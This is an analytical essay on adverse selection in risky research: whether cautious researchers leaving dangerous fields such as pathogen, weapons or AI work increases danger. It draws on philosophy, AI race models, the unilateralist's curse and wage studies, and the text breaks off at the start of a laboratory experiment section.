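# Adverse selection in risky research: why the most cautious researchers may leave a dangerous field to the less cautious

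## The claim and its origins

Some research endangers people outside the laboratory, for example by risking an outbreak of a pathogen or producing a weapon that may be used. Researchers who worry about such outcomes often decline to enter the field, or leave it. Adverse selection in risky research is the hypothesis that their absence can increase the danger, because they may be the ones who would have taken the most care, and the work then passes to people who take less. Versions of the idea have appeared in moral philosophy and in arguments over nanotechnology and AI.

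The hypothesis rests on five factual claims, and any of them can fail.

1. Researchers able to do the work disagree about how dangerous it is. If they all agreed, fear of the danger would not sort them. (Disagreement already causes trouble where anyone can act alone, since the person who most underrates the harm will go ahead, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.)
2. The more worried researchers abstain. Worry can also draw people in, if they think a field needs someone to make it safe. That produces advantageous selection, in which the more cautious are the likelier to enter or stay.
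3. Enough people remain for the field to continue. A field that three laboratories keep alive may stop when one of them closes.
4. Other people fill the empty places. An abstainer's replaceability is the probability that someone else does the work that he or she would have done. It is high for a standard post with forty applicants and low for a rare skill.
5. The replacements work less carefully than the abstainers would have. Where strict rules fix how everybody works, the exchange may change very little.

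Each claim sounds reasonable alone, so it is easy to overrate the argument as a whole. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. Most of the claims are matters of degree, so this figure is only a reason to be less confident.

Abstaining from dangerous research can change both how much of it is done (the volume effect) and how carefully the remaining work is done (the composition effect). Suppose an unusually careful researcher leaves a group of ten. If her post stays empty and the other nine carry on as before, the group's average level of care drops, but so does the danger, because less work is done. If a careless person takes the post, the amount of work stays the same and the danger rises. The danger could also rise with the post empty if she had been checking her colleagues' work and they grow sloppy without her.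 A drop in average care therefore leads to harm only if her replacement is less careful or the people who stay lose her influence.

### The used-car market

According to Siegelman (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, insurers coined the term "adverse selection" for customers' use of private knowledge of their own risk when deciding whether to buy a policy. The economist George Akerlof gave the process its classic model in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which showed how bad used cars can drive good ones off the market.

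In his example, put roughly into dollars, owners value their used cars at anywhere from $0 to $2,000, spread evenly. Buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does, so every car ought to be sold. But only the owner knows how good a car is, so all cars sell at one price. If that price is $1,000, owners who value their cars at more than that keep them. The cars still for sale are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them too, and the average value falls again. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

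The parallel with research is loose. Akerlof's buyers want good cars and would pay more for them if they could recognise them. An employer in a hazardous field may know which applicant is more careful and still prefer the other, because care takes time and outsiders bear most of the harm. Akerlof compared his market with Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good, but noted that the comparison was incomplete, since people can presumably tell bad money from good. Research may therefore fit Gresham's law better than Akerlof's model. When Akerlof's market shrinks, buyers and sellers both lose sales they would have gained from, whereas people who abstain from dangerous research hope the field will shrink.

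Siegelman's essay, subtitled "An Exaggerated Threat," is a warning that adverse selection can be sound in theory and still have little effect, even in insurance, where the term originated.

### What "cautious" means

The word "cautious" conflates a high estimate of the risk, a moral reluctance to take part, and careful working habits. A biologist may put the chance of an escape at one in a hundred when her colleagues put it at one in a million. A chemist may refuse to work on nerve gas even if the laboratory handles it safely. A technician may check every seal twice without having a view on whether the project should exist.

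Whether researchers abstain depends largely on how risky they think the work is and how morally reluctant they are to do it, while much of the harm from the remaining work depends on the working habits of those who stay. The argument therefore holds only if people who are alarmed or reluctant are also, on average, more careful workers.

The effect of abstention depends on whether the people alarmed by the research are also more careful, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of the qualified people in a field are alarmed, and all of them leave. If 80% of the alarmed and 40% of the unalarmed work carefully, the share of careful workers falls from 60% to 40%. If 60% of each group work carefully, the share stays at 60%, and abstention affects only the amount of research. If 40% of the alarmed and 80% of the unalarmed work carefully, the share rises from 60% to 80%.

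There are reasons to expect a positive correlation between how dangerous researchers think the field is and how careful they are. Someone who thinks an accident is likely has more reason to guard against it, and precautions take time that a less worried colleague may prefer to spend on results. But habits also come from training and supervision, which have little to do with a person's views about the field. A meticulous researcher may even rate the danger low because she trusts her own precautions, in which case the careful people stay. Reasoning alone does not settle whether the correlation is positive or negative, or how strong it is.

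### George the chemist

Much of the argument appears in a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the strain of living on his wife's earnings is damaging the family. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older man answers that the laboratory will remain if George refuses, and that the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along "with greater zeal". He confides that he is helping George partly because this other man alarms him.

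Williams stipulates that if George refuses the job, it will "certainly" go to a rival whom the older chemist knows to be next in line. In life, this is usually uncertain. The trouble with the rival is that he would get more done, not that he is careless. George would be useful in the post because he would be a lukewarm weapons researcher, and his refusal would increase the volume of weapons research. In the ordinary version of the argument, abstention reduces the volume of research, or at worst leaves it unchanged, but lowers the care taken.

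Williams was not recommending that George take the job. He thought utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences alone, would say that George obviously should. But he expected many people to doubt it, because they hold that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and less so for other people's. Someone who holds this view can accept every factual claim in the adverse-selection argument and still refuse the post. Williams also conceded that philosophical examples arbitrarily limit the available options, and that critics might raise this objection particularly against George's case. A real George could keep looking for other work, or campaign against the laboratory.

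George could also take the job and work against it from inside. Talanker's *George the Chemist* (2021) treats the case as a dilemma about sabotage and duplicity, in which George has to hide his opposition to get the post ahead of someone more eager. He hides his scruples because the employer wants enthusiasm, which reverses Akerlof's market, where the seller of a bad car hides its defects. An employer who screens for enthusiasm would keep out most applicants like George even if they all applied.

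The older chemist's point goes further than the more familiar replacement excuse, which justifies an act by saying that someone else would do it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover began an essay, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), with arguments that a weapons scientist might use. The scientist agrees that his country would do better without the research, but adds, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he does not. This excuse requires him to show only that refusing makes no difference. If he claimed that refusing makes things worse, he would also need evidence about how the next person would behave.

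### Joy, Kurzweil and relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, extended the question from one man's job to whole fields of science. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000) dealt with genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms). Joy feared things that copy themselves, because a single accident or attack might spread without limit. He considered defensive shields and settling space, but found them inadequate. He concluded that the realistic course was "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

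Joy mostly proposed collective measures. He wanted verification like that for biological weapons but on a far larger scale, an ethical code for scientists resembling the Hippocratic oath, and a readiness to blow the whistle. He also wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work on reliable software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine that day coming. The adverse-selection argument applies to this kind of private decision because it leaves the researcher's place open to others, whereas a verified ban, if it works, stops them from filling it.

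Joy saw why it would be hard to stop others from replacing researchers who left. The fields that worried him consist largely of dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm. He thought nuclear technology had separated reasonably well into civilian and military work, but genetics and nanotechnology had not. Companies were also developing these two fields for profit, so they had good reason to fill any vacancy.

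The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied to Joy that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He shared much of Joy's alarm and said that he often ended up defending Joy's view of what was technically feasible. According to Joy, Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which still implies considerable danger. Yet Kurzweil opposed relinquishing broad fields. Two people with comparable fears drew opposite conclusions about whether to carry on, so a high estimate of risk does not by itself lead people to abstain.

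Kurzweil objected that abandoning broad areas would push them underground, beyond ethics and regulation, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners" such as terrorists would be the only ones with deadly expertise. He did not think nanotechnology could be stopped anyway, because all of technology is trending towards miniaturisation and a great many separate projects pursue it. He did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that researchers not build physical devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment.

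The replacements Kurzweil describes are outlaws working under a prohibition, whereas George's rival is simply the next applicant. The underground version is also harder to believe without evidence, and Kurzweil cited no field that had gone underground and kept its pace. Hidden groups have trouble getting equipment and skilled colleagues, and they can no longer draw on published work from an open field. Joy's favourite precedent was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which he said it made because the weapons took enormous effort to create but would be easy to copy afterwards. If a technology is like that, careful researchers who do the hard part are helping the careless ones, and everybody is held back when the careful ones abstain. Kurzweil's conclusion holds only if the less responsible groups can develop the technology unaided.

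### The 2023 exchange

The AI version of the claim was circulating by March 2023, when the economics blog Marginal Revolution published *A brief observation on AGI risk and employee selection (from my email)*. The correspondent, Ben R., wrote that stigma would discourage "prosocial and thoughtful" people from AI research, and that the field had to maintain its ratio of good people. Ben R. did not ask whether a smaller field might be less dangerous even with a worse ratio.

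Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, soon applied roughly this kind of stigma. In *Request*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Soares (2023) asked people to stop doing capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful rather than safer. He expected everyone to die if developers built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, before they understood what they were doing. He still thought humanity should build AGI eventually, and he addressed only those who advance capabilities "directly and purposefully". He exempted alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, when their work advances capabilities as a regretted side effect.

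Commenters on Soares's post questioned who would listen. One, who was looking for a job in AI safety without much success, asked whether front-end programming at OpenAI would count as harmful, or engineering at Google on something other than AI. Another predicted that nobody would think the request applied to them, since people who advance capabilities would class their own work under the exemption. Someone else replied that the exemption did give people a rationalisation, but that the request would still have a real and perhaps substantial effect. Another commenter asked how the request could work "given that China exists", which applies the replaceability objection to a whole country. These commenters are not a representative sample of AI researchers, but the job-seeker who worried about front-end work is the sort of person a moral appeal removes first.

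On 28 May 2023 another LessWrong contributor replied with *Devil's Advocate: Adverse Selection Against Conscientiousness*. The contributor asked what happens when people call a field dangerous and urge the conscientious to avoid it. If few people have the background to contribute, the contributor argued, the field slows down, and it may stop making progress if it falls below a "critical mass" of contributors. But if the field already has a critical mass, the warnings select against pro-sociality, thoughtfulness and conscientiousness. The contributor believed that machine learning had passed that point and advised thoughtful people to join the strongest teams and be "a voice of reason in the room", an early version of the argument later made for joining AI companies.

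The critical-mass condition is useful, but the reply treats slowing a field and making it less careful as alternatives, when both can happen together. A field may have plenty of people to keep going and still be short of its best ones. Abstention would then have both effects, and whether it helped would depend on the balance between them. The advice to be a voice of reason also depends on having influence over colleagues and managers, which is different from keeping a worse candidate out of a job.

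One reader of *Devil's Advocate* replied that the advice might depend partly on how likely a company was to get things right. If OpenAI was certain to fail whatever its staff did, conscientious people should spend their time elsewhere, and Soares's advice was sensible if he believed this, as the reader thought he did. If OpenAI had a good chance of getting things right, marginal improvements could matter a great deal, and the contributor's reasoning was more persuasive.

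Another commenter under *Devil's Advocate* argued that thoughtfulness and conscientiousness have no bearing on anyone's ability to produce aligned AI. These traits affect only the willingness to build AI at all, and Meta, OpenAI and Google employ people to build it, so no one can refuse and keep the job. The commenter concluded that discouraging conscientious people from joining does not make catastrophe any more likely.

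The point about employment is strong because it identifies the decision a conscientious employee is least able to make. The premise that character has no effect on the result is a much broader claim. An engineer who will never refuse to build a system can still insist on another month of tests, or report a failure that a colleague would have left out. It matters who holds the job when staff can make such choices and the choices affect the system's safety. If managers and release dates determine those choices in advance, careful and careless employees produce much the same system, and staying away affects only the volume of work.

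## What formal models predict

Simple models show how disagreement, replaceability and harm from replacement researchers combine, and how large each must be before abstention does more harm than good.

### Selection on risk estimates

Suppose a project would do 10 units of harm. Many people are qualified to work on it, and each estimates the harm without knowing the true figure. Their estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean equal to the true figure of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds of them fall between 6 and 14.

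If people join only when their own estimate is below 10, half of them join, and their mean estimate is about 6.8. The project's staff therefore underrate its harm by about a third, even though the profession as a whole is right on average. The people who stay out overrate the harm by the same amount, with a mean estimate of 13.2.

The 6.8 comes from the formula for the mean of a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with one side cut off. If estimates have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and people join when their estimate is below a threshold t, then:

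mean estimate of joiners = μ − σ × φ(α) / Φ(α), where α = (t − μ) / σ

Here Φ(α) is the share of people who join, and φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. With a threshold of 10, α is 0, φ(0) is about 0.399 and Φ(0) is 0.5, so the gap between the joiners' mean and the true value is 4 × 0.399 / 0.5, or about 3.2.

| Standard deviation | Threshold | Share who join | Joiners' mean estimate | Gap below the true value |
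|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 84% | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 50% | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 16% | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 10 | 50% | 3.6 | 6.4 |

When the threshold equals the mean, doubling the spread of opinion doubles the gap. So selection should be weak for hazards that experts understand well, and strong for new hazards that they disagree about widely.

Public disapproval of a field might lower the threshold, which widens the gap but also shrinks the field. When the threshold falls from 10 to 6, the share who join falls from 50% to 16%. If nobody takes the empty places, average harm per person would have to more than triple for total harm to rise. The drop in numbers can therefore easily outweigh even a large shift toward less cautious researchers.

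An employer with a fixed number of posts may raise pay until it fills them. If disapproval costs every candidate the same, an equal pay rise cancels it and the same people join as before. The staff become less worried only if the disapproval weighs more on people who already thought the work dangerous, or who mind more about harming others. (Economists have tested a labour-market model of this kind in the laboratory.)

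People also join for money, curiosity or love of the subject, and these motives weaken the sorting. Suppose people's thresholds vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 4, independently of their estimates. Half still join, but their mean estimate rises from 6.8 to 7.7.

The effect on carefulness may be modest. Suppose estimates and carefulness both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3. With a single threshold of 10, the joiners are only about 0.24 standard deviations less careful than qualified people in general.

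The example is also built on the assumption that the average estimate is correct, which nobody can check in advance for a hazard that has never occurred. If the true harm were 6.8, the joiners would be right on average and the abstainers would have misjudged it. A survey could show that people inside a field worry less than comparable people outside it, but not which group is mistaken.

### When abstaining backfires

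Consider one researcher who would do an expected harm of h1 if she stayed. If she leaves, someone else takes her place with probability r, her replaceability, and does harm h2. Leaving therefore changes the expected harm from h1 to r × h2. It backfires if:

r × h2 > h1, or equivalently r > h1 / h2

If a researcher would do 1 unit of harm and her replacement would do 3, leaving raises the expected harm only when the chance that someone replaces her is above about 33%. At a 50% chance, leaving raises the expected harm from 1 to 1.5, and at 20% it lowers it to 0.6. This break-even chance is 50% if the replacement would do twice as much harm as she would, and 91% if the replacement would do 10% more. If the replacement would do no more harm than she would, leaving can't raise the expected harm.

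The change in harm splits into the two effects of abstention:

r × h2 − h1 = −(1 − r) × h1 + r × (h2 − h1)

The first term on the right is the volume effect and the second is the composition effect. With h1 = 1, h2 = 3 and r = 1/2, the volume effect is −0.5 and the composition effect is +1, which gives the net rise of 0.5.

In this formula, h2 is all the harm a replacement does, whether through carelessness or speed. For George, the chemist in Williams's example, r is 1, so his refusal backfires if his rival would do any more harm than he would.

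So far the calculation treats the researcher as idle once she leaves. When her next job prevents v units of harm, or does equivalent good, leaving backfires only if r × h2 > h1 + v. With h1 = 1 and h2 = 3, a v of 0.5 raises the break-even replaceability from 1/3 to 1/2, and with a v of 2 or more, leaving can't backfire even if a replacement is certain. If she moves to another dangerous project, v is negative and leaving backfires more easily. If her replacement gave up equally dangerous work elsewhere, the harm he would have done there is avoided unless somebody replaces him in turn. Any harm her colleagues do because she no longer checks their work counts against leaving.

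Researchers who are easy to replace may rarely have much worse replacements. Where many people compete for a post, the runner-up is probably much like the winner. If replaceability (r) is 0.95 and the runner-up would do 5% more harm, leaving still reduces expected harm, but only by 0.25%. If the post requires a rare skill, the next candidate could be far worse, but the post may also go unfilled.

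The selection example gives a rough idea of how much worse a replacement might be. With a correlation of 0.3 between worry and carefulness, the average abstainer is 0.48 standard deviations more careful than the average joiner. Suppose harm rises by 50% for each standard deviation of care lost. A typical joiner would then do about 1.2 times as much harm as a typical abstainer, and the break-even replaceability would be about 82%. Abstaining would increase harm if the person held an ordinary, competitive post, but not if the employer would struggle to replace them. A weaker correlation would move the break-even point closer to 100%.

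### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement among researchers can also cause harm when none of them has left the field. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

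If each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the probability that at least one of them acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five people each independently have a 10% chance of acting, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is 41%. With twenty people, that chance rises to 88%.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p, each person's chance of acting, from errors of judgement. Each person estimates an action's value to everyone, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the action beneficial. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. Everyone in the model wants the common good, and the errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The group acts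 too often because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. If any one person can block an action, the most pessimistic person decides, and the group acts too rarely.

One example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released one or two dozen European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

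The unilateralist's curse resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the item's value. Sensible bidders therefore bid less than their estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate a similar correction for people who can each act alone, in a case where true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If there are two such people, each should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54. If there are four, the threshold rises to about 1. Researchers who join a dangerous project could similarly ask why so many qualified colleagues stayed out. The paper's general remedy is a "principle of conformity", a norm against acting alone.

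Unlike adverse selection, the unilateralist's curse can occur without anyone leaving the field, because it requires only that researchers decide independently. It also depends on the most optimistic researcher's estimate, whereas adverse selection concerns the typical researcher who remains. If four of five scientists would never publish a dangerous result and the fifth would, the result comes out whether or not the four resign. Their departure matters only if they could have dissuaded or outvoted the fifth, or if someone more willing to publish replaces one of them.

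Bostrom and colleagues consider letting everyone who is able to carry out an action vote on it, but note that this could skew the result by excluding people who never developed the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. Suppose nine scientists could have learned a hazardous technique, and five of them think nobody should use it. If three of those five never learn it, the remaining six would vote four to two in favour of using it, even though the nine opposed it by five to four and nobody has become more careless.

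Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but questioned how often it matters in practice, because society already has institutions that make use of individual error. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even though rivals might be more cautious, because later trials are meant to catch dangerous drugs. An entrepreneur with an unpopular idea will probably fail, but an economy benefits when many such people try.

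Armstrong thought the curse does apply to very rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies. He gave the example of experiments that might make flu viruses more dangerous. The researchers defended them with internal reviews, reviews by like-minded colleagues and appeals to the value of knowledge. These methods are suited to ordinary research rather than to a small chance of catastrophe. He also observed that people disagree more where there is little past experience, because they have to rely on theoretical models. Selection on risk estimates grows with disagreement, so it should be strongest in these areas.

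*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, was a more hostile reply. Its author listed people who did good by defying those around them, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. The author argued that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of having better ideas already discourage people from acting alone, and that a further norm of deference would slow progress everywhere. The author also argued that people already understand the dangers in areas that need special caution, such as weapons technology, and that well-meaning individuals acting alone do little of the damage there.

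The post relied on a concession by the curse's proponents, Bostrom and colleagues, who had written that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle in the past would have made things better. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas had been franker in an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), where they admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this "embarrassing for our argumentation".

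"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that the successes of acting alone may be more memorable than the failures, but it also considers how acting alone could have been beneficial overall. Humanity may have been lucky, as if it had placed one large bet on science and won, in which case people should still stop acting alone. Or the curse may have offset a habit of deferring too much, in which case removing the curse would help only if that habit had already faded. The 2016 version of the paper suggests that the habit may have faded in science, where researchers now win prizes for originality.

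The historical objection is weaker for research that could cause a catastrophe. When Semmelweis defied his colleagues, the possible harm was limited and others could have corrected a mistake. A long record of beneficial dissent in such cases is weak evidence about releasing a pathogen. One commenter on the LessWrong post similarly said that acting alone is good "until it suddenly isn't". Another replied that people in every age could say the same of their own technology.

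### Races that reward cutting corners

People may also take too little care because they are competing, whatever they think of the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

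Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Safety varies only between 0 and 1, so a large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e / µ. But if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n among n teams, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The cost is therefore ε/n. Gain and cost balance when:

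s = µ / (e × n), or full safety if this is more than 1

Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises when skill matters more. If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', weaker teams take more risks, and a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x / (e × n − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and takes only as much care as its lead permits. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to the same limit.

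With µ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ (the importance of skill) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

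All the teams in this model dislike disaster equally, so replacing one team's leader with someone of the same outlook has no composition effect. A leader less intent on winning (a lower e) would take more care. But if competition forces everyone towards the same level of safety, cautious staff can change little by staying. If a whole team withdraws and no new team replaces it, the danger falls in most cases.

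*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens when a single company holds back. In this model, AI companies choose how much computing power to use for capabilities research. Going faster improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company destroys what all of them own. Each company therefore keeps the benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the risk. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan took the 75% from a scenario and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts.

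In Gan's model of three companies, when one slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than it would if a common rule bound everyone. If one company slows slightly, its rivals slow too when the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps regardless of who wins. When the prize is worth less than that, they speed up and replace part of the work that the cautious company gave up, which is similar to replaceability.

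The level of danger also affects whether firms race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that face a shared risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. The firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria. When the danger is high, only restraint is.

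Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* reached the seemingly opposite result in 2013, that ignorance is safest, because its teams choose their safety level only once. They cannot respond later to what a rival does, so knowing that the rival is close can only tempt them to take less care.

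*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) presents a simpler game in which two developers are each either always safe or always unsafe, and an unsafe developer may lose everything. If the maximum probability of that loss is below about 52%, being unsafe is the only equilibrium. If it is above about 92%, being safe is the only equilibrium. Between those values, either behaviour can persist.

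These cut-offs suggest that selection and competition could reinforce each other. Suppose the true risk in that game is 60%, so that mutual safety is possible. If both developers employ only people who underrate the danger by a third, as in the example with a threshold of 10, they will estimate it at about 41% and see no reason to be safe even if the other developer were. No paper cited here models this combination, and the effect would occur only if staff estimates determined company policy.

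Firms may keep racing even when they correctly believe that the danger is severe. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that remain exposed to the existing danger after they stop advancing. Stopping spares them only the added danger from further progress, so their restraint depends on how fast the danger grows. Firms that already face a high risk also have less of a future to protect. In the paper's main model, by contrast, stopping removes the danger altogether, and a higher risk always shortens the race.

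### When danger attracts careful people

In insurance, caution can make people more likely to buy cover. David Hemenway proposed this in 1990 under the name "propitious selection", an early version of what economists now call advantageous selection. He argued that some people avoid risk in general, so they both take precautions and buy insurance, while others do neither. Simple theory predicts the opposite, that the people most likely to have accidents will be the keenest to insure. *Propitious Selection in Insurance* (Hemenway, 1992) reported survey evidence consistent with his proposal. People with motor liability cover were less likely than others to drink and drive, and more likely to look after their health.

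de Meza and Webb (2001), in *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets*, turned the idea into a model of a whole market. Reckless people take few precautions and have little wish to insure. But the careful customers keep premiums low, and the low price attracts some of the reckless as well. A tax on insurance drives these reckless customers out, and can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. This result depends on insurers having administrative costs.

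Caution leads people to buy insurance, which reduces their own risk, but it keeps them out of hazardous projects, because joining one usually looks like taking a risk. A dangerous field would attract careful people if they saw joining as a way to reduce the danger.

Cautious researchers are more likely to join a dangerous field if the harm would fall on everyone. A chemist who fears poisoning herself can avoid it by working elsewhere, but a biologist who fears a pandemic is no safer for refusing the job. The field also needs jobs in which one person can reduce the risk, such as running safety tests or deciding whether an experiment goes ahead. Suppose a recruit expects to prevent a fixed fraction of the total harm, at some personal sacrifice. The benefit of joining then rises with her estimate of the harm, so she joins if her estimate is above a threshold rather than below it. If everyone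 reasoned this way and the threshold were still 10, the mean estimate among those who joined would be 13.2.

A real field might attract both kinds of recruit. In the earlier example, where estimates have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, suppose that people with estimates below 8 join because they see little danger, people with estimates above 14 join to reduce it, and everyone in between stays away. About 47% join, and roughly a third of them are alarmed. The mean estimate in the field is 9.1, compared with 5.4 if only the unworried had joined. This average could mislead if the alarmed recruits all work in a separate safety group with no say over the experiments, because the people doing the dangerous work would still have a mean estimate of 5.4.

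De Meza and Webb's tax on insurance drives out reckless customers because they value insurance least. A similar tax would not necessarily work in research. If people join a hazardous field only when their estimate of the harm is low enough, the most worried members are the closest to leaving. An equal burden on everyone, such as an entry fee or a long compulsory course, would drive them out first. A fine for skipping precautions would fall mainly on the careless.

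## What experiments and wage data show

The adverse-selection argument depends on two claims, that reluctant people leave harmful work to others and that those others do more harm. Economists have tested both claims by offering volunteers, mostly students, small sums for tasks that hurt a charity. They have also studied wages, because employers should have to pay more to attract staff if people consider their industry immoral.

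Participants in these experiments knew what harm each task did, so they did not have to estimate the chance of a disaster. They differed in how much they minded doing that harm, which is only one meaning of "cautious". The results therefore apply more directly to someone like George, who objects to weapons research in principle, than to a biologist who thinks her colleagues underrate the risk of a lab escape.

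### Wages in disreputable industries

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, a working paper that the *Review of Economics and Statistics* has since published, start with a simple model. A worker accepts a job if:

w − c − θ × I ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of effort, θ (theta) is the worker's aversion to immoral work, I is how immoral people consider the job, and u is what the worker's best alternative is worth.

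Suppose the effort costs 5, the alternative is worth 20 and the job's immorality is 1. A worker with no aversion to immoral work will take the job for 25, one with an aversion of 10 for 35, and one with an aversion of 30 for 55. An employer who needs two of them and pays everyone the same must offer 35, and the most reluctant worker stays out. The model therefore predicts that immoral work pays more and that the people who mind it least do it. The worker with no aversion also earns 10 more than he would have accepted, because the wage must be high enough to attract the second worker.

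In this model, people are averse to taking part personally, whatever the consequences. Someone who cared only about consequences might want a job in a harmful industry, for example to design safer products at a tobacco or firearms company, a possibility Schneider and colleagues mention.

Adam Smith made the wage prediction in 1776. He traced the "exorbitant rewards" of actors, opera singers and opera dancers to the disrepute of their professions. He expected their pay to fall if public opinion changed, because more people would apply.

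To look for such a premium, Schneider and colleagues chose 20 Swiss industries, including weapons, gambling, tobacco and parts of finance, and asked 177 students to rate how moral or immoral each was. They took hourly wages from the national labour force survey for 2010 to 2016. After adjusting for workers' age, experience and managerial duties, industry size and other factors, they found that wages were 14.8% higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality.

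The researchers had picked these industries themselves, and their choice might have favoured their hypothesis, so they asked research assistants who did not know the research question to pick a second set of 50. With this set, the premium was 7.4% using ratings from 45 students and 9.1% using ratings from 303 people broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland. The 95% confidence interval around the lowest estimate runs from 2.0% to 12.9%, so the true premium could be quite small.

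These are only correlations. Industries with a bad reputation may differ from others in ways the survey does not record, such as job security or the skills they need. Banks, for example, may pay well for reasons unrelated to morals. Some raters may also have judged an industry harshly because they resented what it pays. The wage data also do not measure the workers' own scruples.

If workers in an industry hold unusual views, the industry may have changed their minds, or it may have attracted people who already held those views. *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* compares these two explanations for party politics. Uncommitted workers adopted the politics of a new workplace, but registered Democrats and Republicans did not, and the average effect was too small to explain how politically segregated American workplaces are. Job choice could explain the segregation. The median Democrat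 or Republican would give up 3% of annual wages for a similar job that suited their politics. Selection can therefore have a larger effect than adaptation, although people may change their minds about a technical hazard more easily than about their party.

### An experiment in harmful advice

Schneider and colleagues also built labour markets in a laboratory, where they could make jobs differ only in their morality. The 2017 experiment had 240 participants from the subject pool of two Zurich universities.

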